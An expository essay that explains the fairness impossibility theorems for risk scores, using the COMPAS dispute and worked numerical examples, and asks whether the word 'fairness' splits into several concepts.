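# Fairness Impossibility Theorems and Whether "Fairness" Has One Precise Meaning

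## The question and the definitions it needs

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and other defenders of the program replied that its scores were fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whether Black or white.

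Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the same Florida records and proved that if reoffending is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups must make errors at different rates in the two groups. Several theorems of this kind have appeared since 2016. They concern fairness criteria, which are precise conditions proposed as a definition, a requirement or a sign of fairness. Some people argue that if several reasonable definitions of a fair prediction cannot all hold, then "fairness" must be a name for several different things. Whether that follows depends on more than the mathematics, beginning with what exactly the criteria are.

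### Scores, outcomes and the two-by-two table

A predictor gives each person a score, R, which users generally read as the probability of some outcome, such as reoffending or repaying a loan. Y is 1 for a person who turns out to have that outcome and 0 for a person who does not. People with Y = 1 are called positives and people with Y = 0 are called negatives, whether the outcome is good or bad. A is the person's group. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positive, written P(Y = 1 | A = a), where the bar means "among those for whom". Most users also turn the score into a yes or no by flagging everyone above some cut-off, and D = 1 for a person who is flagged.

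Take an invented group of 100 people, 40 of them positive, and a predictor that flags 50.

| | Flagged (D = 1) | Not flagged (D = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (Y = 1) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives | 40 |
| Negative (Y = 0) | 20 false positives | 40 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the predictor wrongly flags, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of positives that it fails to flag, 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flagged people who are negative, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The two fractions have the same numerator but different denominators, and much of the COMPAS dispute is about which denominator to use.

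Each social group has its own table, and most of the criteria require some fraction to be the same in every table. The base rate comes from the right-hand column, and the predictor's designer cannot control it. It is also only as accurate as the records. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that tools meant to predict crime in fact predict arrest, so a group whose members the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data.

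### The criteria

Demographic parity holds when the predictor flags the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b. For scores, the matching condition is that R is statistically independent of A. The idea is that if being flagged brings a loan or a college place, each group should get a proportionate share of them, regardless of outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues note that someone might want to ignore outcomes because the records of Y are worse for one group than for another, or because the gap in outcomes results from injustice. But a predictor that never made a mistake would violate demographic parity wherever base rates differ. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that many writers reject the criterion because it ignores base rates.

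Equalized odds holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group. In symbols, P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. The version for scores, called separation, requires R to be independent of A among people with the same Y. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a weaker condition that matters for the proofs. The average score of negatives must be the same in each group (balance for the negative class), and so must the average score of positives (balance for the positive class).

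The intuition here is that people who behave alike should be treated alike. When balance for the negative class fails, negatives in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is closest to the viewpoint of the people being judged, such as a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble and wants to know whether his chance of release depends on his race.

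A score is calibrated within groups when, in every group, a share s of the people given score s are positive: P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s. For example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive. Sufficiency is weaker and requires only that the share at each score be equal across groups: P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = b). COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, which are not probabilities, so strictly speaking its defenders were claiming sufficiency. The difference matters little, because an analyst can make a score that satisfies sufficiency calibrated within groups by replacing each value with the share of positives among the people who received it.

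Calibration is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone who gets it. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines a college that scores applicants from 1 to 10 on their chance of graduating. Men with a 7 graduate 70% of the time, but women with a 7 only 60%. An admissions committee that learned this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score, which a common score is supposed to prevent.

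Predictive parity holds when the share of flagged people who are positive is the same in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). In the table above, that share is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Predictive parity has the same motive as calibration but applies to a flag instead of a score. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction, not the outcome, when deciding.

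Calibration and predictive parity are different conditions, though their similar motives make them easy to confuse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score takes the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the cut-off is 0.5. In one group the predictor flags 80 people at 0.6 and 20 at 0.9, so 48 + 18 = 66 of the 100 flagged people are positive. In another group it flags 20 at 0.6 and 80 at 0.9, so 12 + 72 = 84 are positive. Each score implies the same chance of being positive in both groups, but being flagged does not. Predictive parity can also hold without calibration. Suppose half the flagged people in each group have one score and half have another, with 60% and 90% positive at those scores in one group and 70% and 80% in the other. Both groups average 75%, so predictive parity holds, but neither score implies the same chance of being positive across groups. Sufficiency guarantees predictive parity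 only when the score has just two values. Chouldechova (2016) stated that sufficiency always carries over to the flag, and the 2017 revision of the paper corrects this.

Hedden works through eleven criteria, and Fleisher mentions a count of twenty-one, but the theorems and the disputes about them mostly involve these four and their close relatives. The old maxim "treat like cases alike" cannot determine which criterion is right, because it does not specify which likeness matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the maxim supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Two people count as alike under equalized odds if they have the same outcome, and under calibration if they have the same score.

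### What it is for a word to split

A word splits when several non-equivalent precise concepts each have a good claim to it and usage does not select one of them. A concept has a good claim, roughly, if it fits a substantial part of how competent speakers use the word, meaning the cases they apply it to and the reasons they give when challenged. A word has not split if only one concept has a good claim to it, even if that concept took a long time to state precisely. It also has not split if several concepts are plausible but a closer look at usage selects one.

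Discussions of the theorems often confuse the claim that two fairness criteria are not equivalent with the claim that they cannot be satisfied together. "Divisible by two" and "divisible by three" are not equivalent, since four meets only the first, but six meets both. Showing that two fairness criteria are not equivalent doesn't require a theorem, and the arithmetic about calibrated scores and flags was enough for that pair. The theorems prove the further claim that certain criteria cannot be satisfied together, except in special cases, chiefly equal base rates and perfect prediction.

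For a word to have two meanings, the concepts it covers need only be non-equivalent. If they agree in nearly every case, its speakers might never notice the difference. When two definitions of fairness are jointly unsatisfiable, however, whoever builds a predictor has to give up at least one, and the people who care about it will complain. This is probably why a dispute over a court's risk scores raised the question of what "fairness" means. But conflict doesn't prove a difference in meaning. Someone who has promised the same evening to two friends cannot keep both promises, and this doesn't show that "promise" has two meanings.

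### The argument under test

Set out in steps, the argument from the theorems to the word is short.

1. Each of several criteria has a good claim to the word "fairness".
2. The criteria conflict: outside special cases, no predictor satisfies them all.
3. So the word "fairness" covers several concepts.

The theorems establish only premise 2. A proof about R, Y and A would be just as valid if the criteria were called "property one" and "property two". Premise 1 has to be supported by how people use the word "fairness" or by moral argument. Chouldechova makes this point in passing when she calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues describe their three conditions in one place as potentially different notions of fairness and in another as "variants of the same general goal", and their theorem holds under either description.

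The step to the conclusion also has a gap, as the two promises show. It needs the further assumption that a single concept cannot have conflicting requirements, which is a claim about concepts that no statistical result could establish.

What a conflict between criteria shows also depends on whether they are meant as definitions of fairness, necessary conditions, sufficient conditions or evidence. If two criteria both define one concept, they must be equivalent, so a single case that separates them shows that something is wrong, even without the theorems. If both are necessary conditions, conflict means that no predictor is fair outside the special cases. If both are only sufficient, conflict is not a problem, because a predictor that meets either one is fair. If they are evidence of fairness, conflict means that the evidence will usually be mixed. Researchers use criteria in more than one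 of these ways. Fleisher notes that people who audit a predictor treat a criterion as necessary, taking a violation to show bias, while people who train a predictor to satisfy a criterion treat it as sufficient. Hedden thinks the criteria are plainly not definitions, even if the people who proposed them call them that, and treats them as proposed necessary conditions.

Fleisher also comes close to the inference under test, writing that the criteria "cannot serve to characterize a unified conception of fairness" because nothing ordinarily satisfies them together. This seems right about the criteria taken together, since a concept that required all of them would apply to almost nothing. But it follows only that this list does not characterize a unified conception, not that none exists.

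### Four readings of the theorems

On the dilemma reading, fairness is one concept with several demands, and no predictor can fully meet them all. Hedden attributes this pessimistic view to many scholars, and Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, remark that "the genre of much work on algorithmic fairness is tragedy." Those who hold it accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Evidence for this reading would be that people who fully understand the theorem and choose one criterion still think that violating the other wronged somebody. If their sense of wrong goes away once they see why the conflict was unavoidable, the dilemma reading loses much of its support.

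Hedden defends a single-criterion reading, on which one criterion is a real requirement of fairness and its rivals are not. He argues for calibration by describing a predictor that is obviously fair yet violates the other criteria. On this reading, Premise 1 is false, because the rivals only seemed to have a good claim. Counterexamples that survive scrutiny would favour this reading, particularly if they came with an explanation of why the rejected criteria had looked so attractive. Someone could also hold this reading with equalized odds, instead of calibration, as the real requirement.

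The several-concepts reading accepts the whole argument. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, scholars in the field "often talk past one another" because they have not made clear what they take fairness to require. One would expect this if the word stands for several concepts, but it is weak evidence, since people who share a concept and hold different theories of it also talk past one another. It would be better evidence if disputes dissolved once each side named its criterion. Applying one criterion to loans and another to bail, with no feeling of having changed the subject, would not by itself support the reading, because one concept may require different things in different settings. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a similar reply to Hedden, that morally distinct kinds of prediction call for different criteria. To support the several-concepts reading,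 the variation would have to persist within one setting, among people who agree about the facts.

Fleisher himself holds the indicator reading, on which the criteria are fallible signs of fairness and fairness is not itself a statistical property. Premise 1 fails again, because none of the criteria is meant to define "fair". A patient can have a high temperature and a normal blood count without the word "ill" having two senses. Two kinds of evidence would favour this reading: violations that matter more or less depending on background knowledge, such as how the data came about or who chose the outcome, and unfair systems that pass every test. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example of the second kind. A bank that discouraged half of one group from applying for loans could still satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and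 calibration among those who did apply, and nobody would call it fair. The chapter nonetheless treats the criteria as having moral content, calling them "one facet" of what makes a system fair, which is more than an indicator and less than a definition. Hedden also leaves some room for indicators, since he allows that a violation of the criteria he rejects may be some evidence of unfairness.

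## What the impossibility theorems prove

The second premise of the argument about the word "fairness" is that the criteria conflict. The proofs of this are short and all use the same fact: a group's average score is a weighted average of the average score among its positives and the average score among its negatives, with weights set by the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates therefore can't match on all three averages unless positives and negatives have the same average score.

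### Calibrated scores with balanced averages

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can be both calibrated within groups and balanced for the negative and positive classes only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

In both exceptions, a predictor can meet all three conditions. A perfect predictor does so by giving every positive a 1 and every negative a 0, whatever the group. If base rates are equal, say 40% in each group, a predictor can give everybody a 0.4, which meets the conditions but doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives. Exactly 40% of the people with that score in each group are positive, and the average score is 0.4 for positives and negatives in both groups.

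To see why nothing else works, take a group with base rate p. Let x be the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives (the small y is an average score, not the outcome Y). By calibration, 100 people with a score of 0.7 include 70 positives, and their scores also add up to 70. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positives, and its average score is p. But that average is also a mixture of x and y:

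(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The odds of being positive, p/(1 − p), differ between the groups if their base rates differ. Multiplying 1 − y by two different odds gives the same x only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must have a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

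In the Florida records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, if reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, the equation gives people who do not reoffend an average of 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants. Black defendants who do not reoffend therefore score 16 points higher on average than their white counterparts, even though the score is calibrated and reoffenders have the same average in both groups. If reoffenders average 0.9, the gap shrinks to 4 points, and it disappears only if they average 1.

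In this theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the predictor has access to the true share of positives among people with any given combination of recorded features. It may also use group membership and randomise. The conflict remains even then, so it does not come from poor data or from a rule against looking at race.

Mitchell and colleagues remark that one could call the exceptions utopian, though they represent "two very different utopias". One is a world without a disparity in outcomes, and the other is a world without uncertainty. The first is also less generous than it sounds, because equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions without making it automatic. Suppose half of each group is positive. In the first group the records are informative, so half the people get 0.9 and half get 0.1. In the second they are not, so half get 0.6 and half get 0.4. Both sets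 of scores are calibrated, but positives average 0.82 in the first group and only 0.52 in the second. (Hedden's thought experiment against the balance conditions also uses groups with equal base rates.)

The predictor could repair this by discarding information. If it picked 15 out of every 16 people in the first group at random and gave them a score of 0.5, positives in that group would average 0.52 too. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any such repair reduces accuracy, since every score that differs from the most accurate one has a strictly greater loss. They also show that if the predictor must give people with identical records identical scores, deciding whether any informative score meets the three conditions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

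### How much slack there is

No real score meets the conditions exactly, so the theorem would matter little if it were easy to come close. Kleinberg and colleagues address this with an approximate version. Let ε be a tolerance, so that with ε = 0.05 each equality need hold only to within 5% of the quantities compared. If a score meets all three conditions to within ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

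f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

Because f(ε) goes to zero as ε does, a score can almost meet the conditions only in a situation close to one of the two exceptions. But even a small ε can allow a situation fairly far from both. At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. Groups with base rates of 51% and 39% are further apart than that, so the average score of their positives would have to be at least 0.895, which is hard to achieve. At a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, so groups 12 points apart count as having approximately equal base rates, and the theorem puts no limit on the score. For a 12-point gap, the theorem limits the score only at tolerances below about 1.2%.

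This doesn't mean that a score within 5% exists. It means only that the function f is too blunt to rule one out. An exact calculation is possible, and it follows from an identity in the appendix of *The Pokémon Theorem* by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026). Call the groups a and b, with base rates p_a and p_b. Let d₁ be the difference between their average scores among positives (group a's minus group b's), and d₀ the same difference among negatives. If the score is calibrated within groups, then

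p_b × d₁ + (1 − p_b) × d₀ = (p_a − p_b) × [1 − (y_a − x_a)].

The left side is a weighted average of the two differences that balance would make zero. The right side is the gap in base rates multiplied by a number that depends on how well the score tells positives from negatives in group a. The difference y_a − x_a is 0 for a calibrated score that gives everyone in the group the same value, and 1 for a perfect score.

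In the example where positives average 0.6 and negatives 0.42, y_a − x_a is about 0.18, so at least one of the two differences must be at least 12 points × 0.82, or 9.8 points. With a better score, for which y_a − x_a is 0.5, this minimum falls to 6 points, and at 0.9 it is about 1 point. The minimum violation, measured by these averages, can never exceed the gap in base rates, here 12 points, because negatives cannot average more than positives under a calibrated score. Whether a violation of that size is acceptable is not a mathematical question. On this account, a 12-point gap in base rates is no problem for someone who accepts differences of 12 points, but someone who insists on two points needs a very good score, one for which y_a − x_a is at least 0.83.

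*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives a related equation that also holds for uncalibrated scores. It links miscalibration and imbalance to the score's mean squared error and the difference in base rates. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, either the error or the difference in base rates must be zero, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

In the approximate theorem, "almost perfect prediction" means that the average score of positives is close to 1, which is not accuracy in the everyday sense. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) draws this distinction and proves a version of the result in terms of accuracy. In the invented group of 100 people from the two-by-two table, the predictor is right about 70 of them. If each person's score is the share of positives among those with the same flag, flagged people get 0.6 and the rest get 0.2. The 40 positives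 then average only 0.5, because 30 of them are flagged and 10 are not.

### Flags and Chouldechova's identity

Courts and banks often act on a flag instead of a score. For flags, the conflict follows from an equation that Chouldechova derives from the two-by-two table. In this equation, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are positive, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups.

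A group of N people contains pN positives. The predictor flags all of them except the share FNR, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. Among flagged people, false positives stand to true positives as 1 − PPV stands to PPV. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

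For the invented group of 100, this comes to 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/3, which matches the 20 out of 60 in the table. The equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any predictor that flags at least one positive. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds of being positive.

The table below compares two predictors on two groups of 2,000 people each, with base rates of 51% in group a and 39% in group b. The first predictor has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. The second has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups.

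| | First predictor, group a | First predictor, group b | Second predictor, group a | Second predictor, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,020 | 780 | 1,020 | 780 |
| Negatives | 980 | 1,220 | 980 | 1,220 |
| True positives | 663 | 507 | 663 | 507 |
| False positives | 442 | 338 | 294 | 366 |
| Share flagged | 55% | 42% | 48% | 44% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | **45%** | **28%** | 30% | 30% |
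| PPV | 60% | 60% | **69%** | **58%** |

Under the first predictor, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but defendants who would not reoffend are flagged 45% of the time in group a and only 28% in group b. Under the second, those rates are equal, but a flag is less reliable in group b. If flagged defendants go to jail, 42% of those jailed from group b would not have reoffended, compared with 31% from group a. So defendants in group a who would not reoffend can complain about the first predictor, and flagged defendants in group b can complain about the second.

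The identity alone does not determine which error rates differ between the groups, by how much, or in which direction. A designer who wants a PPV of 60% in both groups could equalise the false positive rates at 30%. The false negative rates would then be 57% in group a and 30% in group b, so the predictor would miss a far larger share of the positives in group a, which has the higher base rate. This is why Chouldechova concludes only that "some level of imbalance" in the error rates must exist.

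Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which defendants flagged as high-risk receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' expected penalties is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the maximum is twelve months in jail and the minimum is none, then under the first predictor, people in group a who would not reoffend spend on average about two months longer in jail than their counterparts in group b. Among those who would reoffend, expected penalties are the same because the groups' false negative rates are equal. If a flag brings help instead, as with some scores that probation officers use to allocate support, the same difference in false positive rates benefits group a.

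Chouldechova's impossibility result has exceptions besides perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ, a predictor can have equal error rates and equal PPVs across groups only if it produces no true positives or no false positives. A predictor with no false positives can still miss most positives. Suppose it flags only the clearest 10% of positives in each group. Its false positive rate is 0, its false negative rate is 90% and its PPV is 100% in every group. This satisfies predictive parity, which concerns only flagged people, but violates sufficiency, which also requires unflagged people to be equally likely to be positive in each group. Here they are not, because the base rates differ.

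### The three pairs

Neither theorem involves demographic parity. But when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency can hold together, except in degenerate cases. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove versions of all three conflicts in their textbook, and Matsui Smola and Smola restate them with exact exceptions.

**Demographic parity and sufficiency.** These criteria cannot both hold when base rates differ between groups, even if prediction is perfect. Sufficiency means that the share of positives at each score is the same in every group. Averaging these shares over a group's members gives its base rate. Demographic parity for scores means that every group has the same distribution of scores, so if both criteria hold, the base rates must be equal.

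The conflict depends on using sufficiency rather than the weaker predictive parity. Suppose a predictor flags 1,000 of the 2,000 people in each group, and 600 of the flagged people in each group are positive. Demographic parity and predictive parity both hold. Sufficiency also covers the people who aren't flagged, and it fails because 420 of those 1,000 people are positive in group a, compared with 180 of 1,000 in group b.

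**Demographic parity and equalized odds.** The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the predictor flags, or 1 − FNR. The predictor flags a share of each group equal to FPR + p(TPR − FPR). If both groups have the same error rates, the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the second predictor in the table, that is 12 points × 0.35, or about 4 points (48% versus 44%). The difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the predictor is no more likely to flag positives than negatives. The exception for this pair is therefore a predictor that carries no information about the outcome, such as a lottery.

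*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes a further exception when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a university predicts whether students will drop out, remain enrolled past the normal time, or graduate. Two groups have the same share of graduates but different shares of students who drop out and who stay on. If the predictor cannot tell those last two outcomes apart, it can treat the groups identically on both criteria and still be informative about who will graduate. The exception requires that the groups differ only in ways the predictor cannot detect, which Grazioso and colleagues expect to be extremely rare in practice unless somebody engineers it.

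**Equalized odds and sufficiency.** These are roughly the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. A score can satisfy both only if it distinguishes every positive from every negative with certainty, though its labels may be wrong. The proof Kleinberg and colleagues gave for their three conditions extends to this pair. If a score satisfies both criteria, sufficiency allows its values to be relabeled so that it is calibrated within groups. The old scores had the same distribution among positives in each group, and likewise among negatives, so the new ones do too. All three conditions therefore hold, and the new score must be perfect. *Beyond Impossibility* gives the example of a predictor that flags all the negatives and none of the positives. It is wrong about everyone, but anyone who knew this could reverse its predictions to correct them all.

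The three conflicts also differ in strength, and in how they change as prediction improves. With a 12-point gap in base rates, a calibrated score must average 12 points higher in one group than in the other, however accurate it is, so its conflict with demographic parity is fixed in size. The conflict between calibration and balance, the two sides of the COMPAS dispute, weakens as prediction improves and y − x grows, as the figures of 9.8, 6 and 1 points showed. The conflict between balance and demographic parity gets stronger, because if positives average the same score in each group, and negatives do too, the groups' overall averages differ by 12 points × (y − x). If the second premise of the argument is that the criteria "conflict", it covers both a permanent 12-point violation and one that more data might reduce to a point or two.

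### The reach of the proofs

The proofs use only proportions within groups, so they hold however the predictions are made. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result applies equally to an algorithm and to a system of human decision-makers. The same equation applies to COMPAS and to a judge who privately estimates each defendant's chance of reoffending. Removing the software would leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure, because judges seldom write down their estimates.

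The proofs also treat base rates as given. That is reasonable for past records, but people sometimes change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response and proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold, even if the groups face different costs and the evidence about them differs. Chouldechova's identity still holds for whatever behaviour results, so unless the predictor is degenerate, the rule must in effect have led the groups to equal base rates, which is one of the known exceptions.

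The theorems apply to groups of any kind, not only groups of people. Suppose it rains on 51% of days in one town and on 39% of days in another, and a forecaster gives calibrated but imperfect chances of rain for both. Then the average forecast for dry days must be higher in the wetter town, or the average forecast for rainy days must differ between the towns, or both. Nobody would say that this makes the forecaster unfair to a town. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example closer to the disputed cases. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or its average estimates must differ between men and women who don't carry the disease, or between men and women who do. Some people would find this unfair and others would consider it a harmless consequence of the biology, even if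 they agreed on every number.

The equations must therefore leave out whatever makes a gap in false positive rates unfair to defendants, such as what being flagged does to a person or why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to handle a conflict between the criteria. The proofs are sound whether or not both conflicting criteria have moral weight. If only one does, a designer can drop the other without wronging anyone, but if both do, every predictor outside the exceptions leaves somebody with a legitimate complaint.

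## How far the conflict extends and how it can be avoided

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of comparisons between groups can settle whether a predictor is fair when people's records can take infinitely many values. A predictor can pass every test on the list while the groups still differ in some way that a further test would detect. Unlike the theorems of 2016 and 2017, which concern particular combinations of criteria, this result applies to any finite list, and it doesn't depend on unequal base rates or on any conflict between the criteria.

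### Criteria as directions

Many fairness criteria require the average of some function of a person's record to be equal across two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for anyone the predictor flags and 0 for everyone else, so its average is the share of the group that is flagged. Equalized odds requires this share to be equal across groups among actual positives and also among actual negatives.

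Suppose a record shows only whether a person has a prior arrest and whether they have a job.

| Record | Share of group a | Share of group b | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest, no job | 35% | 25% | +10 |
| Prior arrest, job | 15% | 25% | −10 |
| No arrest, no job | 15% | 25% | −10 |
| No arrest, job | 35% | 25% | +10 |

The last column is a vector containing everything that distinguishes the two groups' records. A criterion is also a vector, since it assigns a number to each kind of record. The difference between the groups' averages is the dot product of these two vectors, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The averages are equal when the dot product is zero, which means geometrically that the vectors are at right angles. A predictor that flags everyone with a prior arrest corresponds to (1, 1, 0, 0), and 10 − 10 = 0, so it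 satisfies demographic parity. So does a predictor that flags everyone without a job, which corresponds to (1, 0, 1, 0). But a predictor that flags only people with both a prior arrest and no job violates demographic parity, because it flags 35% of group a and 25% of group b.

In the general case, if every test on a list gives zero, the difference between the groups is perpendicular to every direction on the list. If that difference is not zero, a test along its own direction must fail, because the dot product of a nonzero vector with itself is positive.

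With four kinds of record, three suitable comparisons are enough to show that two groups have the same mix. Real records include quantities such as income, for which no finite list of comparisons is enough. Matsui Smola and Smola therefore use a characteristic kernel, a standard device that represents a group's whole distribution of records as one vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Two groups have the same vector only if they have the same distribution.

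They also show that for any finite list of comparisons, two groups can pass every comparison and still differ. Suppose the list has m comparisons, and we change how common each of m + 2 kinds of record is in one group. The m averages must stay the same and the shares must still add up to 100%, which gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknown changes. Equations of this type always have a solution other than "change nothing" when there are more unknowns than equations, so some change in the group's make-up passes every test.

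Even an infinite list of comparisons can fail to detect differences between two groups. Calibration amounts to such a list, with a separate comparison for each way of weighting the scores, but they all involve only the score and the outcome. Two groups' records can therefore differ in other ways even when the groups have the same base rate, the same distribution of scores, the same error rates at every cut-off and equally well calibrated scores.

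In practice, a few comparisons may capture nearly all of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of the difference remained after the best few comparisons, and in the COMPAS data the remainder was too small to measure after two. The "best" comparisons are the directions in which the pooled records vary most, and they need not resemble any fairness criterion that people argue about.

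### Endless comparisons and the meaning of the word

In this theorem, any difference between the groups' records counts as a possible unfairness, whether or not the predictor uses it. Suppose a bank's records include height, but its predictor ignores it. Men and women differ in average height, so a criterion requiring equal averages is violated, even though no applicant would have grounds to complain. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

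The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that "fairness" covers several concepts. It yields infinitely many non-equivalent comparisons, and if each one marked a separate concept, the word would have infinitely many senses, which nobody believes. Most of the comparisons don't qualify as fairness at all, and anyone who thinks that three or four of them do must explain what distinguishes those from the rest.

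The theorem is also no evidence against fairness being a single concept. "Has the same distribution as" is a single precise concept, yet Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite set of comparisons establishes that it applies. A word can therefore have one exact meaning without having a finite test. The theorem still matters for auditors, since a predictor that passes four tests may fail a fifth that is important. This is consistent with the indicator reading. It is also consistent with the view that fairness requires calibration, because meeting a requirement for fairness need not guarantee it.

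### Keeping calibration and equalising one kind of error

The conflicts that matter are between criteria that could plausibly be called fairness, and researchers have proposed several ways to avoid them. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps calibration within groups but gives up half of the balance requirement.

As before, let x and y be the average scores of a group's negatives and positives, and let p be its base rate. The equation for a calibrated score then becomes 1 − y = [(1 − p)/p]x. If we plot 1 − y against x, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope set by the base rate. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. A designer can still choose a point on each line so that the groups have the same x, the same y, or the same weighted total of the two errors, x and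 1 − y. Pleiss and colleagues prove that equalising two different weighted totals also requires perfect prediction.

A designer can equalise one type of error between two groups by making the score less accurate for the group with less of that error. For example, if the base rates are 51% in group a and 39% in group b, and positives average 0.70 in both, a calibrated score gives negatives an average of 0.31 in group a and 0.19 in group b. To close this gap, the designer picks people in group b at random and replaces their scores with 0.39, the group's base rate. The score remains calibrated because 39% of a random selection from the group are positive. But the designer has to replace the scores of 61% of group b, which lowers the average for its positives from 0.70 to 0.51. This creates a 19-point gap among positives and doesn't benefit anyone in group a.

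If nobody can improve the scores in the worse-served group, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors. Pleiss and colleagues find their result hard to accept, because the solution withholds information about randomly chosen people in settings such as courts and hospitals.

Sometimes the repair is impossible. If positives have an average score of only 0.6, negatives in group a average 0.42. A calibrated score can give negatives in group b an average of at most 0.39, which happens when everyone in the group has the same score. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS. On census income data, they could equalise the false negative rates of men and women, measured by average scores, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The repair did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, and the totals for middle-aged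 and older patients were nearly equal to begin with.

### Calibrated scores and equal errors in the flags

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) requires the scores to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out because each concerns a single output, either a score or a flag.

The second predictor in the earlier table, which has equal error rates, illustrates the idea. In group a, 69% of flagged people and 34% of unflagged people are positive. In group b, the figures are 58% and 24%. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated by construction. Flagging everyone who scores above 50% then reproduces the original flags, with their equal error rates.

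In general, this works if some flag with equal error rates is informative enough that, in every group, the share of positives reaches the cut-off among flagged people and falls below it among the others. Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted real COMPAS scores in this way, with a cut-off of 0.54, and removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. This is compatible with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues report on the same tool, because they tried to equalise the average score of negatives, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar equalised only the share of negatives above the cut-off.

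The average scores still differ. In the example, negatives average 0.45 in group a and 0.34 in group b. Predictive parity also fails, at 69% against 58%, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. The result also depends on the cut-off. A judge who raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 would still flag 48% of group a but nobody in group b. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that holds for a range of cut-offs, but it makes the scores less accurate and works in fewer cases. Their method also changes some people's scores at random.

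Calibration means little in the two-score example, because a score can hardly mean the same thing in both groups if people from different groups never share one. This objection doesn't apply to the full method, which uses more score values.

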